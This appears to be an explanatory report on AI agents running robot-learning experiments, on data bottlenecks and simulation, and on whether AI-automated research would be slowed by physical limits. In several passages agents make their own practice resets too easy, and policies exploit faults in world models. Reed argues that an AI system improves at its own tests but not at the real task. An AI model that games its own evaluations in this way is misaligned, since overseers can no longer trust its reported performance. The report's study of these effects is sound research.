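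| Model | Robot time in practice | Attempts in practice | Score, fixed program | Score, model in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29 hours | 355 | 70% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60 hours | 597 | 41% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49 hours | 672 | 36% | – |

Practice normally ended early if the robot succeeded ten times in a row, which happened in six runs with fixed programs. Only one of those six programs then succeeded in all ten new scenes, and two succeeded in four. The agents' resets had made practice too easy. Opus 5 had to turn the T by more than 90° in 10 of its 64 practice starts, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. Any robot that prepares its own practice could make it too easy, including the ones in ENPIRE, although people guided the design of the resets there.

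The SEAR team also examined all 116 failed or partly successful tests of the fixed programs. In 87 of them, the program had stopped at a limit or rule the agent had set, or had used a motion the agent had chosen, often after a single bad result. Fable 5.1, for instance, had set the arm's maximum reach at 0.49 m, but tilting the gripper would have extended it to 0.56 m.

Keeping GPT-6 Astra in control more than doubled its score, partly because it could detect and correct mistakes. However, a typical test took 12.8 minutes of robot time with a model in control, compared with 3.8 minutes with a fixed program. Each model's result comes from one practice run, so the ranking could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

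### Choosing the best version is expensive

An agent that produces many versions of a policy has to decide which to keep. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) tested this in simulation with AgenticRobotics, a system in which one agent manages a training project and hands jobs to others. The system records every measurement, can recover from crashes and promotes a new version only if the improvement is large enough.

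In one project, the agent tried to raise average success on ten household tasks above 70%. Its best version scored 63% over 100 attempts in an early round, and no version from the next 24 rounds beat it. When Yu tested that version over 1,200 attempts, it scored 56.5%, which showed that the earlier score had been lucky.

Yu then compared ways of choosing among eight saved versions from a separate training run. Each method could measure success on five tasks, and Yu judged the version it chose on five others.

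| Way of choosing | Success on the other five tasks |
|---|---|
| Take the last version, as a person might | 60.0% |
| Random search | 54.4% |
| AgenticRobotics, three promotion rules | 50.0–53.9% |

The simple human rule needed no tests, yet it beat every method that relied on measurements. The versions that did best on the first five tasks were not the best on the others, so measuring more carefully barely helped. Yu points out that this training run kept improving to the end, which is the ideal case for taking the last version. In a run that got worse towards the end, the result would probably be reversed. The strictest promotion rule almost never promoted a version that was not an improvement, which makes the system safer to leave unattended but no better than a person at choosing versions.

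Noise of this kind would take a lot of time to overcome on real robots. In Yu's calculations, one of the better statistical tests needed about 700 attempts on average to decide whether a version was 8 points better. A fixed program in SEAR typically took 3.8 minutes per attempt, and at that rate 700 attempts would take 44 hours on one robot or five and a half hours on eight. ENPIRE's agents worked much faster than this, so they probably accepted or rejected many of their smaller ideas on weak evidence. NVIDIA also marks a rise of 12.5 points in the pin-insertion run as "re-evaluate", which suggests that measuring again changed the score more than any of the ideas NVIDIA highlights.

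### Newer models and harder conditions

*PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used agents running GPT-6 Astra on two real arms in November. One agent chose the approach, and another wrote the code and ran the trials. Depending on the task, the agents took from 1.5 hours (collecting blocks in a bowl) to 45 hours (Push-T) to achieve their first complete success. ENPIRE, using one robot and an older model, had taken about five hours on Push-T. The comparison is rough because the robots and targets differed, but the *PyRUA-REAL* agents also had to calibrate the cameras and build their own controllers. Much of ENPIRE's speed may therefore come from its first stage, which its reported times exclude.

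The agents kept improving some programs that already worked, cutting the time to stack and unstack five blocks from 285 seconds to 156. For seven of the eight tasks, the final programs ran without a language model. Success rates on those tasks were 92–100%, including attempts made while the code was still changing. The eighth task, plugging in a network cable, remained unsolved after ten days. With GPT-6 Astra making decisions between movements and some human checks, 10 of 17 attempts at it succeeded.

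Some of the delay came from program review rather than the robots. For a time, a third agent had to approve each program before it ran, and the typical gap between one result and the next trial was 16.9 minutes, compared with 3.4 minutes without the reviewer. People also helped occasionally. In a simulated task, success improved after a person suggested a vision model that the agent had overlooked.

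Two other projects limit what agents do with real robots. In *SimEX* (2026), the agent develops its programs mostly in simulation, to avoid the long series of physical trials and engineered resets that ENPIRE depends on. In *EndoRSI* (2026), an agent improves policies that steer an endoscope, a camera for looking inside the body. A person authorises every physical trial, and the agent cannot access the motors while the robot is switched on.

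Long unattended runs can also fail completely. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes an agent that spent several weeks and 123 rounds of changes on the task of putting condiments on the top shelf of a simulated fridge. According to the SEAR team, the agent never succeeded.

### From single tasks to general robot data

Nearly every physical experiment involved one skill at one workstation. These experiments are good evidence that agents can develop such skills with little help once the station is ready, but they provide much less evidence about collecting the varied data that a general-purpose robot would need. At PyRUA-REAL's pace of 1.5 to 45 hours for a first success, one robot would need roughly 300 to 8,800 hours to succeed once at each of the 195 tasks in ABC-130K. The upper figure is more than twice the length of the dataset. Many household tasks would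 also need a reset that nobody has yet automated.

The agents also collect data slowly. In the SEAR practice runs for fixed programs, the three models made 1,624 attempts in 138 hours, including resets and small tests. That is about 12 an hour, whereas an MT-Opt arm could make 144 an hour. The results can be fragile. In simulation, Opus 5's programs fell to 9% success when the scene camera moved, while the policies it had trained kept 69%.

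A better robot skill does not automatically speed up the next round of research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a policy that grasps more reliably is no better at editing a training script. Agents can reuse lessons from saved code and notes, and ENPIRE's agents used a summary of the pin task when they started the graphics card task. But Xiao and colleagues report no matching run without the summary, so its benefit is unknown.

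Agents may contribute more to general data by writing resets and success checks, because earlier autonomous collection lacked them and so was confined to a few tasks. To measure this, researchers could give an agent and a human team the same robots and number of robot-hours, ask each for a policy that handles many tasks, and test both policies in homes that neither had used. ENPIRE's closest comparison is with an earlier method in which people helped the robot during training. The agents reached 100% on pin insertion sooner, but the test covered only that task and did not count the time people spent preparing it.

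## Whether AI-run research would meet the same ceiling

AI agents have improved individual robot skills within hours, after people prepared a workstation. Much more capable agents might improve the learning methods themselves, so that robots need far less data. They still could not create robots, workplaces or physical contact by writing software, and people disagree about how much this would slow them down.

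### Three quantities behind the ceiling

A rough formula separates what software can change from what it can't:

skills learned per year = H × v ÷ N

H is the number of hours recorded per year, N is the number of hours of ordinary demonstrations a policy needs to learn one skill, and v is the information gained from a recorded hour relative to an hour of ordinary demonstrations.

Suppose 10,000 stations each record 1,800 hours a year, so that H is 18 million. If N is 1,000 and v is 1, those hours are enough for 18,000 skills. If a better learning algorithm cut N to 10 hours per skill, they would be enough for 1.8 million. A higher v helps in the same way. In AgiBot's grocery-restocking study, v was nearly 40 for practice with human corrections.

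| Quantity | What software research can change | What needs machines, people or places |
|---|---|---|
| H, hours per year | automatic resets, fewer stoppages | more robots, sensors, collectors and sites |
| N, hours per skill | learning algorithms, model design, pretraining | real trials to check that a new method works |
| v, information per hour | choice of what to practise, labels, simulation | touch sensors, unfamiliar objects and homes |

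Software can do the least to increase H, because once stations run day and night, H can grow only if more stations are added. N could fall much further. But v can be close to zero, for example when a skill depends on how hard the fingers press and the video shows only the hands.

### An algorithm found inside data centres

The research organisation Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, expects N to collapse. The argument in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) has four steps:

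1. AI systems take over AI research and speed it up greatly, using roughly the computers they already have. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion.
2. They find a learning algorithm that needs about as few examples as a person does, or fewer.
3. The algorithm also works for physical jobs, although the AI systems developed it mostly on digital ones.
4. Companies collect the remaining real-world data within months.

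Step 2 has plenty of room for improvement. Forethought estimates that language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. AI researchers could look for better training algorithms, models that learn on the job from what they have just seen, better synthetic data or an entirely new approach. Forethought is unsure that better training algorithms alone would reach human efficiency, partly because it's unclear how much the learning efficiency of language models has improved so far.

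Step 3 relies on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, produced networks that mastered both games. The transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters but also works for mathematics.

These examples are good evidence that a learning method can work in a new field, but weaker evidence that it will need little data there, since robot policies that use transformers still needed thousands of hours of demonstrations. Forethought's argument depends on the data efficiency carrying over too. Forethought answers that AI companies can check this by developing an algorithm on some digital tasks, testing it on very different ones and on a few physical ones, and repeating until it transfers well.

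For step 4, Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job wearing head cameras and recording their screens for four months, which would yield about 300 years of experience. If an apprentice needs three years to learn a trade, the algorithm could learn 100 times less efficiently than a person and still have enough data, provided that the recordings contain what an apprentice learns from.

At the earlier rate of 875 usable hours per person per year, each job would yield about 292,000 hours, slightly more than Generalist used for GEN-0. Covering 1,000 jobs at once would take a million people and produce 292 million hours, nearly three times the amount Yao estimates a general-purpose robot would need. At $15 an hour, filming would cost about $4.4 billion. Preparing the footage would cost much more, but most of that cost could be avoided if, as Forethought expects, an algorithm can learn from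 messy footage.

Forethought thinks firms that refuse to share what they know are a bigger obstacle. It suggests that AI companies could pay these firms in stock, or train a separate model that only the firm supplying the data may use. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion. But it accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay step 1, since there are few recordings of how people do AI research.

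The plan includes little about robots. Each type of robot would still need some practice of its own, though this might not take long, since GEN-1 used about one robot-hour per task.

### Robots and physical tests take time

Sixteen months earlier, Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) had explained why physical work would change later and more slowly than computer-based research. Data about physical tasks is expensive to gather. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to do the same. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as the system is trained, but building millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

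The two essays are compatible because one is mainly about N and the other is mainly about H. Forethought tentatively estimates that, with abundant AI labour and today's physical technology, the number of robots could double in about a year. At that rate, growing from 40,000 humanoids, roughly the number shipped in the first nine months of 2026, to a million would take nearly five years. Humanoid shipments have recently grown faster than that, but from a very low base.

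Recording people is a way to collect training data when robots are scarce. Forethought expects a period in which AI systems direct human workers who wear cameras and microphones, and guesses that better direction and more manual workers could raise physical output about tenfold. The cameras and microphones could also collect training data while the workers did their jobs.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* raises another problem, the difficulty of testing ideas. Researchers can test on a computer whether a new AI researcher is better than the last one, but they need trials on real robots to test whether a new robot-learning algorithm is better. Automated research could therefore progress much faster on language models than on robots.

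How much this matters depends on how many ideas need a physical test. AI researchers might narrow thousands of ideas down to ten and give each about 700 attempts, the number that one of Yu's statistical tests needed. At 3.8 minutes per attempt, the trials would take about 443 robot-hours, or about four and a half hours with a hundred robots. Testing 10,000 ideas the same way would keep those robots busy for about six months. Fast progress therefore requires digital tests that pick out the right ideas, but in ENPIRE, two of three agents that had solved a task in simulation failed on the real robot.

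Better algorithms would not make a weak robot hand stronger. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kg and the Shadow Dexterous Hand 4 kg, according to figures from the newsletter Construction Physics cited by Inference Magazine. ARIA, a British research agency, is funding new touch-sensitive materials and artificial muscles. AI could propose designs for these, but someone has to make them and test whether they survive, for example, a month of heavy use. A laboratory can test 100 materials at once, but if each month-long round of tests depends on the results of the last, twelve rounds still take a year.

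A strong reply, from a reader's comment under the article, is that people learn to operate an unfamiliar teleoperated robot within hours, so an AI system that could not do so would hardly be superintelligent. On this view, a superintelligent system could control existing robots directly, without waiting for a special robot policy. The SEAR tests give this some support, since GPT-6 Astra did best when it chose the commands itself, though it worked slowly and the tasks were simple. If the reader is right, AI could soon do whatever a skilled teleoperator can do with the same machine. Jobs that no teleoperator can do would have to wait for better hardware.

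### Touch and other missing data

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks current projects are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, fumbled to turn one the right way round and took about four times as long, although she could still see and could still feel forces in her muscles.

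A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks points out that speech recognition and image labelling built on decades of work on recording and replaying sound and pictures. Engineers have no comparable way to record touch and play it back to someone else. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

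The experiment is good evidence that touch makes people faster and surer, but the woman still lit the match. A robot with poor touch might also be able to do many jobs, but slowly. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with the TacClaw gripper, touch helped with some tasks and not others. Their sensor was far simpler than a fingertip, so robots may get much of the benefit without 17,000 receptors. However, most of the large datasets still don't include touch.

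This is a case of a broader problem that Reed (2026) describes in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Even an enormous gain in efficiency is useless when there is no relevant data. Reed argues that for most jobs, the existing text describes the work but doesn't record the steps of doing it, so a model that learns from it is like a chess program trained on commentary instead of games. An AI system confined to a data centre also has no reliable way to tell whether it is improving at such a job. It would get better at its own tests, which may not match the real task.

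Reed is writing mainly about business, politics and war, where success depends on what other people want. Reed's argument about those fields applies less to robots, because a falling cup is far easier to simulate than a market. But the point about misleading tests applies fully, since a simulator that models friction incorrectly will reward grips that don't work on real objects.

### Can simulation replace real practice?

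If simulation were accurate enough, computers could supply most of the practice, and H would depend mainly on the number of processors. Evidence from 2026 favours this much more than earlier results did, especially for picking things up and putting them down.

MolmoBot, from the Allen Institute for AI, learned robot control only from simulation. Software generated 1.7 million successful trajectories across more than 200,000 simulated scenes, varying the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions (*MolmoB0T*, 2026). On a real arm in four settings, the policy succeeded in 79.2% of 120 pick-and-place attempts. A version of π0.5 trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data, including DROID, succeeded in 39.2%. MolmoBot did worse at pulling doors open, which involves more difficult contact. A version trained for this task grasped the handle in 4 of 9 attempts and opened the door in 2,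 though hardware faults caused some of the trouble.

AI agents can now build the simulations as well. In *Real2Worlds2Real*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra pictures or video of a real scene. The agent wrote code to model the objects, compared the simulated scene with the real one and corrected what didn't match. It could also estimate properties such as friction and bounciness from recordings of moving objects. These estimates had an average error of 4.2%, compared with 25% when a language model supplied typical values for the materials.

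For each of five precise tasks, the team trained a policy on 60 real demonstrations and then improved it by reinforcement learning, either on the real robot or in simulation, using the same amount of data in both cases. Each figure comes from 30 attempts on the real robot.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Then real practice | Then simulated practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 67% | 87% | 100% |
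| Stacking cups | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 43% | 87% | 93% |
| Pulling out a tissue and wiping | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Screwing on a bottle cap | 53% | 93% | 93% |

Simulated practice led to 137 successes in 150 attempts and real practice to 127, a difference that could be due to chance. Both were far better than demonstrations alone, so simulation replaced real practice in this stage. Gu and colleagues think simulation helped partly because the simulator placed the objects in more varied positions. The simulation also had to be accurate. When an earlier simulation builder left the teeth off the gears, practice in its version of the scene did not improve gear fitting at all.

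Simulation can also create variety, which is expensive to record. When the team raised the number of simulated scenes from 10 to 1,000 while keeping the number of demonstrations at 1,000, success in unfamiliar scenes kept rising. Adding demonstrations in the same scenes soon stopped helping, much as Lin and colleagues found with real recordings. These scaling tests used one task, stacking cups.

*Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended simulation to a walking humanoid. People recorded 45 demonstrations by controlling a simulated robot, and software adapted these into 4,800. A policy trained on them completed 66.7% of long tasks on the real robot, compared with 46.7% for one trained on real demonstrations. Both policies started from GR00T N1.7, a model NVIDIA had pretrained, so the result doesn't show that simulation could supply all the training data. Generating the data was only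 1.8 times as fast as recording it on a robot, but a company can add computers more easily than humanoids and operators.

Other policies trained in simulation have transferred poorly to real robots. The best policy in *AffordSim* (2026) succeeded in 25% of real attempts overall, with rates ranging from 40% for putting a banana on a plate to 10% for hanging a mug on a rack. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average success rate of 35% after about 800 simulated demonstrations per task. Different robots and tasks account for some of this variation, so the studies don't give a general success rate for simulation. They suggest that policies transfer better when the task is to move an object than when it is to hang, open or wipe something.

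### Learned world models

A conventional simulator needs rules for friction, cloth and liquids, whereas a world model learns their effects from recordings. It can also test policies at very low cost. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a world model whose scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with a public leaderboard of real-robot tests. The world model's tests took 100 hours in total on one H100 GPU, which would cost about $200 at $2 an hour.

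A model's predicted success rates can be close to the real ones on average and still be wrong for the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies with success rates from 29% to 85%. A publicly available video model, fine-tuned for the paper, underestimated the three best by 12 to 18 percentage points. The paper's own world model ranked all eight correctly and was off by 2.8 points on average.

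The opposite error also occurs. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a comparison model often generated video of a successful grasp when the grasp had failed. The paper's new model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. Both studies compared their world models with a conventional simulator, so errors against real robots could be larger.

*WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) compared world models' predictions of policy performance with results on real robots. Models with only pretraining tended to underestimate how well policies would do. Further training on real recordings raised the correlation with real results to 0.87. World models therefore save robot time, but someone has to supply new recordings when the tasks change.

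Practice inside a world model can improve a real robot too. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), practising in a world model called WorldSync improved policies for four real-world tasks, including stacking cups and packing a box. Their success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher than those of policies that had practised in an earlier world model. Each rate comes from 25 attempts, so a 12-point lead is only three more successes.

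Reinforcement learning makes the remaining errors more serious. If the world model lets a gripper lift a cup without properly touching it, the policy may learn to lift it that way. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing whether policies can exploit such faults, and warns that small errors in force can change the result of a grasp or an insertion. Correcting these errors requires recordings of real contact.

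### Showing that failures are rare

Even a perfect learning algorithm would not remove the need for physical testing. A robot might learn a job from a single example and never fail at it, but its maker would need evidence of that before trusting it with something dangerous.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

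n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The table assumes one attempt per minute and no failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts | Robot-hours | One robot, nonstop | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 | 2 days | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 | 3 weeks | 30 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50,000 | 5.7 years | 50 hours |

If one attempt fails, the first row requires about 4,700 attempts instead of about 3,000. Gu and colleagues' robot inserted the peg successfully in all 30 attempts, which rules out only failure rates above about 10%.

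A large fleet could complete the 50,000-hour test quickly. Ambi's parcel machines have already recorded nearly 200,000 robot-hours. But the attempts have to take place in conditions similar to those in which the robot will work. Three million attempts in one kitchen provide little evidence about other kitchens, so the fleet would need access to many homes. Strictly, every change to the policy requires a new test. Testing fifty versions for 50,000 hours each would take 2.5 million robot-hours, or about three and a half months for 1,000 robots running nonstop.

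Developers could reduce the amount of testing by using simulation to reject bad versions and running the full test only on the final version. They could also add a safeguard, such as an independent cut-off. If the policy makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 attempts and the cut-off misses one in 1,000 of those mistakes, an accident happens once in a million attempts. Testing each part takes only thousands of trials, but the cut-off must be tested in thousands of dangerous situations, and someone must show that the two don't tend to fail together. World models can't yet replace these trials, because an average error of 2.8 percentage points is 28 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

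This limit matters much less for folding towels than for lifting a patient, where mistakes are dangerous. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor to make a similar contrast. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades because safety limits how quickly each version can learn from the road.

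### What would settle the disagreement

Optimists and sceptics disagree more about when AI will do physical work than about whether it will. Transformer reports that optimists expect the world to start changing within months of AI taking over its own research, while sceptics think the necessary advances could take five years, 20 years or longer.

The most direct test would be to take a learning algorithm that AI had developed entirely on digital tasks and use it, unchanged, to teach robots many unfamiliar manual tasks. Forethought's central claim would be much stronger if the algorithm needed 100 times less data than current methods on both digital and manual tasks. If it needed 100 times less on digital tasks but cut the data needed on manual ones only by half, Reed and Inference Magazine would have the better case. Some of the manual tasks should depend on touch, and the set should include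 enough different objects and places that the algorithm could not succeed by memorising a few scenes.

A second experiment would test whether a robot fails at a task because of its control or its hardware. Researchers could give skilled teleoperators a robot and as much time as they want, then give the same robot to an AI system. If only the teleoperators can do a task, better software could make the robot do it without new hardware. If neither can do it, the robot probably needs better hands or sensors. An AI system that matched the teleoperators after a few hours with an unfamiliar robot would strongly support the reader who replied to Inference Magazine.

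If Brooks is right, policies trained without touch data will level off on jobs such as lighting a match, however much video they learn from. His position would be much weaker if camera-only policies did such jobs reliably and at human speed. A policy trained without real robot data would be strong evidence for simulation if it could insert plugs, handle cloth and open doors in dozens of unfamiliar buildings, and failed so rarely that measuring its failure rate took thousands of trials.

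Even if the algorithms work, progress could depend on access to workplaces. Forethought's four-month estimate assumes that employers and workers cooperate. Large recording agreements across competing firms would support the estimate. If refusals were widespread, AI companies would have to buy or build their own workplaces, which takes much longer than filming existing ones.
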